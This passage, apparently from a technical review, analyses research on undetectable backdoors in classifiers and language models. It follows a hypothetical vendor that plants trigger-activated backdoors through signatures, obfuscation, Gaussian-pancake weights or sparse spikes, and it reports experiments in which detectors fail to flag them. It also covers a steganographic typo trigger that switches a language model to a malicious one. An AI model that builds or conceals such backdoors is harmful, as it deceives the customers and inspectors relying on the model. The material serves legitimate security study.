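| Authentication, ordinary accuracy | 92.3% / 80.1% | 9.9% / 0.1% |
| Leak tracing, match with a customer's labels | 100% / 100% | 10.0% / 0.1% on average |

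In the leak test, one customer's copy matched another's labels at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, so a leaked copy would be easy to attribute.

These protections hold only against people limited to querying the model, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. Their watermark doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so it survives any change to them. This independence also lets a thief who has the files delete the verifier, and the scenario Ngo and colleagues give for the watermark includes theft by malware or by an insider. A thief could also train a new model on the old one's answers, and the new model would not have the watermark.

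### Hiding the check from someone who reads the weights

Snoogle needs something more if the bank will inspect the network itself. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, which rewrites a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The rewritten circuit gives the same answer as the original on every input. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten circuit came from.

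This is less than people usually expect from obfuscation. Ideally, a scrambled program would reveal nothing beyond its answers, but in 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes iO as the workable, weaker goal that this result did not rule out. It also cites Goldwasser and Rothblum's proof that an efficient iO scheme is "best-possible", meaning roughly that the scrambled program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that does the same thing.

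The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers programs that compute the same function, so it doesn't obviously apply to backdoors. A clean model and one with a signature check compute different functions, since valid signatures exist even if nobody without the key can find them. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that iO's guarantees are not strong enough by themselves to make a backdoor white-box undetectable.

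Kalavasis and colleagues get round this with a pseudorandom generator, PRG, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Snoogle draws a secret seed s* and stores only r = PRG(s*) in the circuit. The input's less important bits now have to carry a seed p and a signature σ. The backdoor opens if

PRG(p) = r and Verify(vk, x_C, σ) accepts

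where x_C is the rest of the input. The argument that an inspector can't see this after obfuscation has two moves:

1. Replace r with a truly random string of the same length. An inspector who noticed the swap would have broken the generator.
2. Observe that the generator almost certainly can't produce that random string. With 128-bit seeds it has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^256 possible strings, so the chance that it can is at most 2^−128. If it can't, the backdoor never opens, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as the clean one. Now iO applies, and the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.

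So no efficient inspector can tell the obfuscated backdoored circuit from the obfuscated clean one. If the seed alone were the trigger, anyone who saw it once could reuse it. The signature prevents this, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues remark that without obfuscation, anyone reading the network would see the secret signing key, but their formula contains only the public key, so non-replicability doesn't seem to depend on obfuscation.

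For neural networks, Kalavasis and colleagues compare Snoogle with a vendor that follows an "honest obfuscated pipeline". Both follow the same steps, except that the honest vendor skips step 3:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Convert it into a circuit that reads each input number to k binary digits. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, this costs at most L/2^k in accuracy. With L = 10 and k = 16 that is about 0.00015.
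3. Insert the check. The leading digits of the input numbers form the signed message, and the trailing digits hold the seed and the signature.
4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert it back into a neural network.

The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and it works for a network trained by any method. iO requires the honest and backdoored circuits to be the same size before obfuscation, so the honest vendor must pad its circuit with idle gates to match the backdoored one, which is larger because it contains the signature check.

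### Language models

Text has no trailing digits in which to hide a signature, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that Snoogle has a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, and a way to read the string back. They give the example of a dictionary of typos, where the usual spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The delivered system contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. If the bits hidden in a prompt form the secret seed, the malicious model answers.

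In the typo scheme, a random 128-bit seed has about 64 ones, so the prompt would need 128 suitable words with about half of them misspelled, and most readers would notice. A better steganographic function might hide the seed with less damage to the text, but Kalavasis and colleagues don't build one. They also leave out the signature, because it is unclear which part of a text should count as the message, so the backdoor is replicable. Padding is also a bigger problem for language models, because an honest vendor would have to add enough idle gates to match a second language model.

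Both versions have simple countermeasures. The bank can add a little noise to numerical inputs, or have another language model correct the spelling in every prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues expect that a modified attack could get past these countermeasures.

### Would an honest vendor obfuscate?

The backdoor stays hidden only if honest vendors obfuscate their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that vendors have good reasons to. Developers of language models often keep the weights secret and sell only the model's answers. With obfuscation, they could hand over the model without revealing their trade secrets, and they would no longer have to pay to answer every query. Microsoft similarly ships Office as compiled code without the source.

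The Office example falls short of what the theorem requires, because compiling is only a heuristic for making code hard to read, and the undetectability proof doesn't cover it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave practical, heuristic obfuscation for later work. Their case for protecting secrets also relies on the ideal notion of obfuscation that Barak and colleagues ruled out in general, and they acknowledge that scrambling the weights doesn't stop attacks that extract private data through a model's answers.

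A vendor with secrets to keep can also run the model on its own servers, which is simpler than obfuscating it. The bank can then only query the model. In that case Snoogle doesn't need iO, because the plain signature backdoor is already undetectable through queries. The assumption that a customer would accept an obfuscated network is most plausible when the customer must hold the model but doesn't mind being unable to read it. A bank that wants to inspect what it bought has good reason to refuse such a network.

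### What obfuscation costs

For now the question is theoretical, because nobody can obfuscate a neural network this way. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes obfuscating a function that recognises a single 16-bit value. This took a 32-core machine about seven hours and produced 31 GB, and each evaluation took about three hours. More recently, Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about a podcast interview with an Ethereum Foundation team, gives figures of over six hours and 50 GB for a 4-bit circuit. Such a circuit has only sixteen possible inputs, so anyone could learn all of its behaviour by trying them. By comparison, the neural network ResNet-18 does nearly two billion multiplications for one ImageNet picture.

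Even the team's figures make the technology look better than it is. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the implementation encrypted a fixed key rather than the whole circuit, omitted a hashing step that the full scheme needs, and used parameters that might be less secure than assumed.

Theoretical progress has been fast. Many schemes build iO out of functional encryption, in which a key reveals one function of the hidden data and nothing else. The conversion used to require a slow encryption for every input bit. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace those encryptions with matrix multiplication and estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. The step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated running time, and almost all the rest is decryption, which their conversion doesn't speed up. In the June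 2026 revision they still write that iO "remains far from practical". The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as an aim for 2026.

The theoretical size of obfuscated programs has also shrunk. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, the bound for a formula with s gates fell from about s^10.92 to s^5, which is still 10^15 for a thousand gates. In newer schemes, the obfuscated program's size grows almost in proportion to the circuit's, but only when a short proof shows that the two circuits being compared always give the same output. The backdoor argument would need a short proof that the generator never outputs the random r, and such a proof may not exist.

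The security assumptions behind iO are another difficulty. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that the construction of iO from well-founded assumptions isn't secure against quantum computers. Diamond iO uses lattices, but its proof relies on a newly proposed assumption and on a variant of an older one, some forms of which researchers have already attacked.

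## Hidden structure in random features

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues described a white-box backdoor that needs no obfuscation. To plant it, Snoogle trains a small network of a standard kind on the bank's own data. It follows a published algorithm, except that it draws the first layer's random weights from a distribution of its own choosing.

### A first layer that nobody trains

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published the algorithm, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. It builds a network with one hidden layer and trains only the output. The hidden layer turns an application x into m numbers, the features:

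φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random weights, one for every number in x, drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each weight by the matching number in x and adds up the results. The shift bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. These weights and shifts never change. The decision is

h(x) = sign(w₁·φ₁(x) + … + w_m·φ_m(x))

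and training only has to find the output weights w, which is the simple task of fitting a linear classifier.

Random features work because, with enough of them, the network behaves like a kernel method, which bases its prediction for a new input on that input's similarity to the training examples. For the formula above, two inputs at distance r have similarity e^(−2π²r²). The similarity is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at 0.5, so the network treats inputs more than about half a unit apart as unrelated.

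Theory and some experiments suggest that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples better than fully trained ones. The backdoor still works in these networks with any method of fitting w, including methods that certify robustness.

### Gaussian pancakes

Snoogle needs weights that look like ordinary normal random numbers but contain a regularity that only it knows. Cryptographers already had something close in the Learning With Errors problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many equations about it. To make each equation, they take the inner product of the secret and a random list, find the remainder after dividing by a fixed number q, and add a small error. They then publish the random list and the result. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient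 method that works with them.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, moved the problem from whole numbers to real ones. Each sample is a list y of normal random numbers together with one more number,

z = γ·⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction, meaning a list of numbers with total length 1, and γ is a scale. The error e is normal with a small standard deviation β, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. If γ·⟨y, u⟩ is 7.32 and e is 0.01, then z is 0.33. The problem is to tell such samples from ones in which z is a random number unrelated to y.

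If we keep only the samples whose z is close to 0, γ·⟨y, u⟩ is close to a whole number for each of them. Plotted as points in space, ordinary normal samples form a round cloud, while the selected ones fall into thin parallel layers at right angles to u. Researchers call these layers "Gaussian pancakes". They are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick, so with γ = 20 and β = 0.01 they are 0.05 apart and 0.0005 thick, in a cloud several units across. The cloud is perfectly normal in every direction at right angles to u, and an inspector who doesn't know u has no obvious direction to check.

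Snoogle keeps the samples with z close to ½ instead of 0, and uses them as the weights gᵢ. Its backdoor key is k = γ·u, so ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5, for every feature.

### One addition flips every feature

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input: x′ = x + k. This adds ⟨gᵢ, k⟩, a half-integer, to the number in the brackets of each cosine. The cosine repeats whenever that number grows by 1, and adding a half-integer reverses its sign. For example, if the number is 0.10, the feature is cos(2π × 0.10) = 0.81. Adding 0.5 changes the feature to cos(2π × 0.60) = −0.81. Adding 3.5 gives the same result, because the three whole turns make no difference.

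Here is a toy network with three features that refuses an application:

| Feature | Bracket before | φ before | Key adds | Bracket after | φ after | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 3.60 | −0.81 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | −1.20 | 0.31 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.45 | −0.95 | 1 |

Before the change, the score is −1.62 + 0.31 + 0.95 = −0.36, so the bank refuses the loan. Afterwards, every term has the opposite sign, so the score is +0.36 and the bank approves it. This works for any output weights, because reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of any weighted sum of them. Snoogle can therefore let the bank's data determine w.

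The layers have some thickness, so the key adds a value like 3.499 or 0.502 instead of exactly 3.5 or 0.5. These small errors could add up and prevent the flip when the original score is very close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that every score is at least some minimum distance from zero. If only some inputs meet this condition, the backdoor is still guaranteed to work on those.

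This is also why a single triggered application reveals the key k. Subtracting the original application from the triggered one leaves k, and adding k to any other application flips its decision too.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a related version that keeps the samples near whole numbers. Adding the key to an input then leaves every feature unchanged, so the trainer can produce two very different inputs that get the same output, but can't reverse a decision at will.

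### The theorem and its price

For a model with d input coordinates and any constant c, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Snoogle can plant a backdoor whose key changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2·d^(1/(2c)). To make the key this sparse, Snoogle picks a few coordinates at random, draws their weights from a pancake-shaped distribution and draws the rest from an ordinary normal distribution.

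With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20. With c = 4, it changes 10 and has length 6.3. For comparison, natural adversarial examples for 10,000 yes-or-no inputs need roughly √10,000 = 100 changes.

The backdoor is white-box undetectable if at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for an efficient quantum computer. One is to find a full set of short independent steps in a lattice, and the other is to decide whether its shortest step is short or much longer. The proof uses a third problem, continuous LWE, which is to tell whether weight lists from an unknown source contain pancakes. If an inspector could efficiently tell Snoogle's networks from honest ones, anyone could solve this problem by using the lists as a first layer, fitting w on the bank's data and giving the network to the inspector. Bruna and colleagues showed that anyone who can solve continuous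 LWE efficiently can also solve both lattice problems efficiently on a quantum computer.

The argument still holds when the inspector has the weights, the training data and the random numbers Snoogle says it drew, since none of these adds any information beyond the lists. So a bank could get proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, strengthened the case that continuous LWE is hard by reducing ordinary LWE directly to it, without a quantum step. Their reduction also covers sparse secrets, which allow shorter keys that change fewer input coordinates.

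However, the theorem only describes what happens as d grows, and at any fixed d a sparser key weakens the guarantee. The proof shows only that finding the backdoor is as hard as continuous LWE in as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries. With c = 4 and d = 10,000, that is ten dimensions, far too few for a lattice problem to be hard.

The key is also easier to notice than its sparsity suggests. In both examples above, each changed number moves by about 2 on average, while the network treats inputs half a unit apart as unrelated. Snoogle's change from $20,000 to $20,013 would require the loan amount to enter the network in dollars. But then two applications one dollar apart would have a similarity of about 3 in a billion, and the network could learn nothing useful from past loans. If the bank scales its inputs so that the classifier can learn, the trigger may push an application well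 outside the range of what the bank has seen, and a simple range check could catch it.

### Why spectral detectors find nothing

Spectral signatures are used to find poisoned training examples, and this attack has none. An inspector might apply the same idea to the weights, treating each gᵢ as a data point and looking for a direction with unusually high or low variance. The weights are unusual only along the secret direction u, but the layers are so close together that they barely affect the variance along it.

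Bruna and colleagues calculated that the effect shrinks exponentially in γ², and their hardness proof requires γ to be at least twice the square root of the number of dimensions. For a key with only ten non-zero entries, γ² is at least 40, and the variance along u differs from normal by less than one part in 10^50. With 1,200 features, chance alone moves a measured variance by about 4%. An inspector would need more than 10^100 features to detect the difference.

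They also proved a hardness result that needs no lattice assumption. It covers algorithms that learn about a distribution only through averages of limited precision, including most methods based on means, variances and higher moments. When γ is large enough for the lattice proof to apply, such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages or exponential precision to tell the pancakes from a normal distribution.

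Some methods, such as lattice reduction, work with individual samples. Lattice reduction searches for short combinations of given vectors, and it finds the secret direction efficiently when the noise β is zero or exponentially small. The backdoor therefore needs enough noise to prevent this. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also recognise the pancakes by trying every direction until the layers appeared.

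### A version in ordinary code

For four years the construction existed mainly as algorithms and proofs. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues implemented it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software.

The hard part is drawing the pancake weights, and the team wrote two samplers for it. The first draws a list of normal numbers, computes z and keeps the list only if z is within a tolerance τ of ½. This is simple, but it keeps only a fraction of about 2τ of the lists. It is also an approximation, because it replaces the gradual edges of each layer with a sharp cut-off. The second sampler picks a layer at random with the right probabilities, draws a position inside it and fills in the other directions with normal numbers. It discards nothing, and its output was consistent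 with the exact formula in a statistical test.

In the main experiment, the model had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key that changed ten inputs. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, against 68.4% for an honest one. The key flipped 86.9% of decisions, well short of the certainty in the theorem. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the tolerance. Their code set τ = s^(−b), where s is the number of inputs the key changes, and chose the smallest exponent b that met one condition of the theory, which was b = 1. The errors in the features could then add up to √1,200 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5, far more than a typical score can absorb. With b = 3 the bound falls to 0.035. A further set of runs compared the settings:

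| Setting | Decisions flipped by the real key | Decisions flipped by a random key | Lowest p-value in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, first sampler | 82.8% | 49.0% | 0.053 |
| b = 3, first sampler | 99.8% | 48.8% | 0.292 |
| b = 3, exact sampler | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.270 |

The sharper trigger's smaller tolerance requires a smaller β, which makes the lattice problem behind the proof easier to solve. These figures don't include that drawback.

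The column for random keys is the most revealing one for Snoogle's business. Collins and colleagues read a rate near 50% as proof that the backdoor responds only to its own key. But if the random keys were about as long as the real one, a customer could also reverse the decision about half the time by adding an arbitrary shift of that size. Someone allowed a few tries would have little need for Snoogle's key, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an outsider can do better than the key holder. The key's advantage is that it is certain to work on the first attempt.

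### What the tests could have caught

Collins and colleagues ran six tests for a difference between backdoored and honest models. Two checked whether the first-layer weights follow a normal curve, and a third, a spectral test, looked for directions in those weights with too much variance. The other three compared the models' scores, their shares of positive decisions, and their patterns of confidence. Every test except the spectral one gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. None of the p-values fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the spectral test found no outliers.

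The team then varied the share of inputs that the key changes from 8% to 50%, using ten combinations of up to 128 inputs and up to 40 changed inputs. With b = 3 and the exact sampler, the key flipped at least 99.9% of decisions in every combination. The test on the weights never raised an alarm, and its results showed no trend.

They ran this sweep because they expected a denser key to be easier to detect, but a denser key is harder for an inspector to find by search. Gupte and colleagues describe an exhaustive search over keys whose non-zero entries all have the same size. With 64 inputs, there are about 240 million such keys that change 5 inputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to try, and about 8 × 10^27 that change 32. This exact search would not find Collins and colleagues' keys, because their entries can have any size, but the sparsest ones still leave an inspector the fewest sets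 of inputs to check.

The tests would probably have passed even if the backdoor had been easy to find. A single weight at one of the key's positions combines a small layered part with a much larger normal part. Its distribution is therefore normal to a great many decimal places, and tests of individual weights could not detect the layers. The spectral test could not detect them either, for the reason given above. No test checked for the layers directly.

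To check that the behavioural tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues ran them on two honest models and again got no alarms. They reasoned that a sensitive test should have raised an alarm, because two separately trained models are never identical. But a good test should raise no alarm when both models come from the same honest procedure, so this result can't distinguish a good test from a useless one. A better check would be whether the tests detect a deliberately bad backdoor, with layers so far apart that they visibly change the variance.

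Passing the tests is still evidence that the samplers work, since a coding mistake that gave the weights the wrong spread would probably have shown up. It also means that someone with ordinary programming skills can build a backdoor that routine statistical checks miss. But passing these tests can't establish undetectability, and neither can the evasion experiments on known detectors. Lattice reduction would be a much more serious test, but a failed attempt would only rule out that one method at that size.

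Collins and colleagues are clear that they did not implement the proof of hardness, and that their sizes came from computational convenience, with no evidence that continuous LWE is hard there. They also left out several other parts:

- They did not check every detail of how the 2022 paper draws its keys.
- They did not test whether the backdoor survives further training or random noise in the input.
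- They did not build the paper's other white-box backdoor, which hides a sparse direction in the weights of a ReLU network.
- They did not try an inspector who chooses each query in light of earlier answers.

They also did not study what evidence the backdoor leaves when people use it. Every triggered application differs from its original by the same list of numbers. A refused customer who buys a cleaned profile and applies again gives the bank both versions. If the bank keeps old applications, it can compare the versions from two such customers and find the same difference, which is Snoogle's key.

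## A hidden sparse direction in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues describe another white-box backdoor, for a one-layer network that uses ReLU in place of cosines. Snoogle again follows the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random weights, giving them slightly more variance along a secret direction. In 2026 two groups tried to plant the same kind of pattern in image classifiers of the kind used in practice.

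### The Sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. In the Sparse PCA detection problem, an inspector receives t points, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide between two explanations:

- All the numbers are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The points come from the same distribution, except that their variance along one secret direction v is 1 + θ.

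The direction v is a sparse unit vector, with only k of its d entries nonzero. The inspector has to distinguish N(0, I) from N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

With 1,000 points of 1,000 numbers each, a direction v with 31 equal non-zero entries, and θ = 0.5, anyone who knows v can measure the variance along it and will get about 1.5. Chance alone would rarely move it more than 0.1 from 1. An inspector who doesn't know v could check each position separately, but the variance in each of the 31 positions rises only to 1.016, too little to stand out from chance variation. Looking for the direction of greatest variance doesn't help either, because in a sample this size pure noise already has directions with a measured variance near 4. There are also far too many sets of 31 positions to try, about 10^59.

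Choudhary and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that no efficient algorithm solves the problem with a constant advantage when k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than

k·√(log d / t)

which is about 2.6 in this example. A denser direction is harder to find, and more points make it easier.

The evidence for this assumption comes from a problem about graphs. In a random graph on n points, a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. The planted clique problem is to tell whether someone has picked k points in a random graph and added every missing link between them. With 10,000 points, a random graph almost never contains a clique much larger than 27, so anyone with unlimited time could detect a planted clique of 50. But despite decades of effort, nobody knows an efficient method for cliques much smaller than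 √n, which is 100 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists several broad families of algorithm whose limits support the conjecture that no efficient method exists.

Berthet and Rigollet (2012), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, showed how to efficiently turn the clique problem into the problem of detecting a sparse direction, so a good enough test for sparse directions would also detect small planted cliques. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, proved a related limit on estimating the direction. They assumed only that locating the whole clique is hard, which is a weaker assumption.

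### The random ReLU network

The honest network in the 2022 paper draws normal random weights gᵢ, computes the features ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), averages them and outputs "approve" if the average exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. Snoogle instead draws the gᵢ from the distribution with extra variance along a secret sparse direction ν, which is the backdoor key. To get an application x approved, it submits x + λν for some number λ. The backdoor can only change refusals into approvals, which is enough for Snoogle's customers.

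The average of ReLU over normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The proof assumes that ordinary inputs have length 1, so σ is 1 and the average is about 0.4. Adding λν to an input raises σ to about √(1 + λ²(1 + θ)). With θ = 0.5 and λ = 2.5, the average becomes about 1.3, well over any sensible threshold.

An honest network reacts almost as strongly. Adding a random vector of length 2.5 to the input, without the key, raises the average to about 1.1. The threshold has to be close to 0.4 to separate ordinary inputs, so a customer could get approved by adding almost any vector of that length. The proof also requires λ to be more than 1/θ, with θ at most 1, so the trigger is always longer than the application it alters. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they made no effort to optimise this construction. Snoogle could not build a viable business on it,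 but it is interesting for how it hides something in the weights.

### An advantage that shrinks too slowly

The 2022 definition requires an inspector's advantage to be negligible. Sparse PCA supports only the weaker statement that the advantage tends to zero as the network grows, at no guaranteed rate. Choudhary and colleagues trace this to the planted clique conjecture, which researchers state only in the weaker form. The formal conjecture in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), for example, allows an algorithm an advantage of up to one third.

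A simple test shows that the gap exists. Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 features, and the inspector adds up the squares of all one million weights. For an honest network, the total is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. With θ = 0.5, the secret direction adds 500 on average. An inspector who flags every network with a total above 1,000,250 would have an advantage of about 14%, without knowing the direction.

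In general, the spike moves the total by θ·√(m/2d) standard deviations, where m is the number of features. If m grows in proportion to d, this test's advantage shrinks only as fast as θ does. A lemma in the 2022 paper allows θ to stay constant, and then the advantage doesn't shrink. Snoogle can't make θ negligible, because the trigger has to be longer than 1/θ and would become impractically large.

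The bank still cannot reliably tell whether a single model is backdoored, because an inspector with a 14% advantage is wrong 43% of the time when honest and backdoored models are equally likely. But a bank that bought many models from Snoogle could combine the evidence from all of them, which would not work if the advantage were negligible.

### Hiding the spike in a trained classifier

Choudhary and colleagues start with a finished, honest image classifier. Most of its layers form an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers. One or more fully connected layers then turn that list into a score for each class. Snoogle leaves the encoder alone. In the fully connected layers, each neuron has its own column of weights w, and Snoogle replaces some of these columns with

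w̃ = w + η + ξ·s

Here s is a secret sparse direction shared by all the altered columns in the layer, ξ is a random number drawn separately for each column, and η is a list of independent, normally distributed noise values.

The term ξ·s carries the backdoor. Snoogle searches for a faint pattern, changing each colour value by at most 24 on a scale of 255, that moves the encoder's output along s. If the output moves by β, a neuron's input changes by about β·ξ. In the last layer, Snoogle gives the largest ξ to the target class. Suppose the ξ values for three classes are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and β is 4. The target's score rises by 4.8, while the other two change by 2 and −1.2. With several fully connected layers, the neurons with the largest ξ in one layer define the secret direction for the next. Ordinary images should have little component along s, so their scores should barely change.

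The noise η makes detecting the backdoor a Sparse PCA problem and contributes nothing to the attack. Subtracting w from an altered column leaves normal noise with extra variance along s, whereas without the backdoor it leaves only normal noise. The problem's θ is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of ξ and τ² is the variance of each entry of η.

The proof shows how an efficient detector could be used to solve a Sparse PCA problem. Someone with a detector could multiply the points by τ, add each one to a separate column of an honest classifier and run the detector on the result. That result would be an honest classifier with noise added if the points were pure noise, and a backdoored classifier if they had a spike, so the detector's output would solve the problem with the same advantage. For a network with several fully connected layers, the proof swaps one layer at a time and adds up the advantages.

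### What happened in the tests

The team planted the backdoor ten times in each of nine classifiers, which covered every pairing of three architectures and three tasks. The architectures were a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, photographed house numbers and German traffic signs. The team then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images.

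| Task and network | Clean accuracy, before → after attack | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
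| House numbers, ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two cases and barely weakened it in three. It also restored accuracy quickly. One epoch raised the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1% but left its backdoor intact, so a bank that judged the repair by accuracy would wrongly think it had worked. Attack success on the traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

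The team ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn, on each backdoored model and on a matching honest model with noise. The mean advantage was 0.12. Across all 90 pairs, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored models and 31 honest ones, FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and Unicorn flagged 28 and 15. Unicorn picked up some difference, but not enough to be useful.

The theorem also covers an inspector who only measures accuracy, and that inspector would do rather well at detecting the backdoor here. Adding only the noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points in any configuration. Adding the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7 to 9.1 points, although the paper's abstract gives 8 points as the maximum. Only the Vision Transformer kept nearly all its accuracy.

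The reason is probably that the experiments used far stronger spikes than the hardness assumption allows. For ResNet-18 on a ten-class task, the formula gives a limit of about 17 on θ, and θ should be much smaller than that. The paper's appendix puts the actual θ at 419 times k or more, which is over 9,000. The team argues that this is compatible with the theorem because the ratio of θ to k didn't grow with layer size across its three networks. But the theorem describes what happens as layers grow, and these layers have fixed sizes. At this strength, an inspector who had the original weights could subtract them from the delivered ones and find that the squared length of the difference was about 19 times what noise alone would produce. Snoogle would therefore have to keep the original weights secret, so it couldn't start from a publicly available model.

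In the experiments, the team also chose the direction differently from the proof, which hides a random sparse one. They took theirs from the encoder's strongest responses to an optimised trigger, then rotated the coordinates so that it counted as sparse. They argue that an inspector can't predict the result because each run of the search ends somewhere different, but they didn't try an inspector who runs the same search.

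### Is a noisy model an honest one?

Even if experiments matched the theory perfectly, the choice of comparison would still be open to dispute. Under the theorem, a backdoored classifier looks like the original classifier plus noise, rather than the original itself. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that, with the noise added, the reference is no longer a model that training would naturally produce.

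Choudhary and colleagues chose the noisy reference because nobody can write down the distribution of a trained network's weights. They instead define a clean model by its behaviour. If the noise is too small to change any of an honest model's answers, the noisy version is also clean, and a sound detector must not flag it. If no efficient detector can tell the noisy version from the backdoored one, then any efficient detector that catches the backdoor must also raise false alarms on clean models.

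The argument is valid given its assumptions, and the noise barely changed the models' behaviour. The noisy and original models agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, and the trigger was about equally ineffective on both. But if no honest vendor ships noisy models, the bank has little reason to care about false alarms on them. It could reject any classifier whose last layers look as if someone had added random noise. Under the 2022 definition, that rejection would be correct, as it would be for an obfuscated network that the bank hadn't ordered.

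So the noisy reference rules out a detector that evaluates models only by their behaviour, but not one that recognises the noise. Choudhary and colleagues claim that a detector's advantage against the noisy model carries over to the original, but this follows only for detectors that examine a model's answers and not its weights. They didn't run the three detectors on the original classifiers or test whether anyone can detect the noise.

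Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU, while many newer networks use other activation functions. This objection is weaker, because the hardness argument concerns only the weights, and ReLU matters mainly for getting the signal through several fully connected layers. The ResNet and the Vision Transformer in the tests had only one fully connected layer.

### Directions the network already has

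Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise. Any classifier that can tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so it has an internal direction that leads from one to the other. Their attack strengthens that direction.

1. The attacker adds an extra layer just before the output and trains the whole network honestly.
2. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the layer's responses to two classes, a source and a target. The direction at right angles to its boundary points from source to target. The attacker keeps only its largest entries and calls the result ν.
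3. The attacker multiplies the layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along ν from σ² to σ² + θ. This would be exact if the weights were independent normal numbers. In a trained network it is an approximation.
4. The attacker merges the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture.
5. A search finds a faint, smooth pattern that moves images of the source class along ν.

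The experiments used ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, with eight pairs of classes for each network. The images came from CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue.

| Measure, across eight class pairs | ResNet18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with the backdoor | 85% to 98% | 87% to 100% |
| Success of the same trigger on the clean model | 19% to 89% | 0% to 96% |
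| Largest loss of clean accuracy | 9 points | 3 points |

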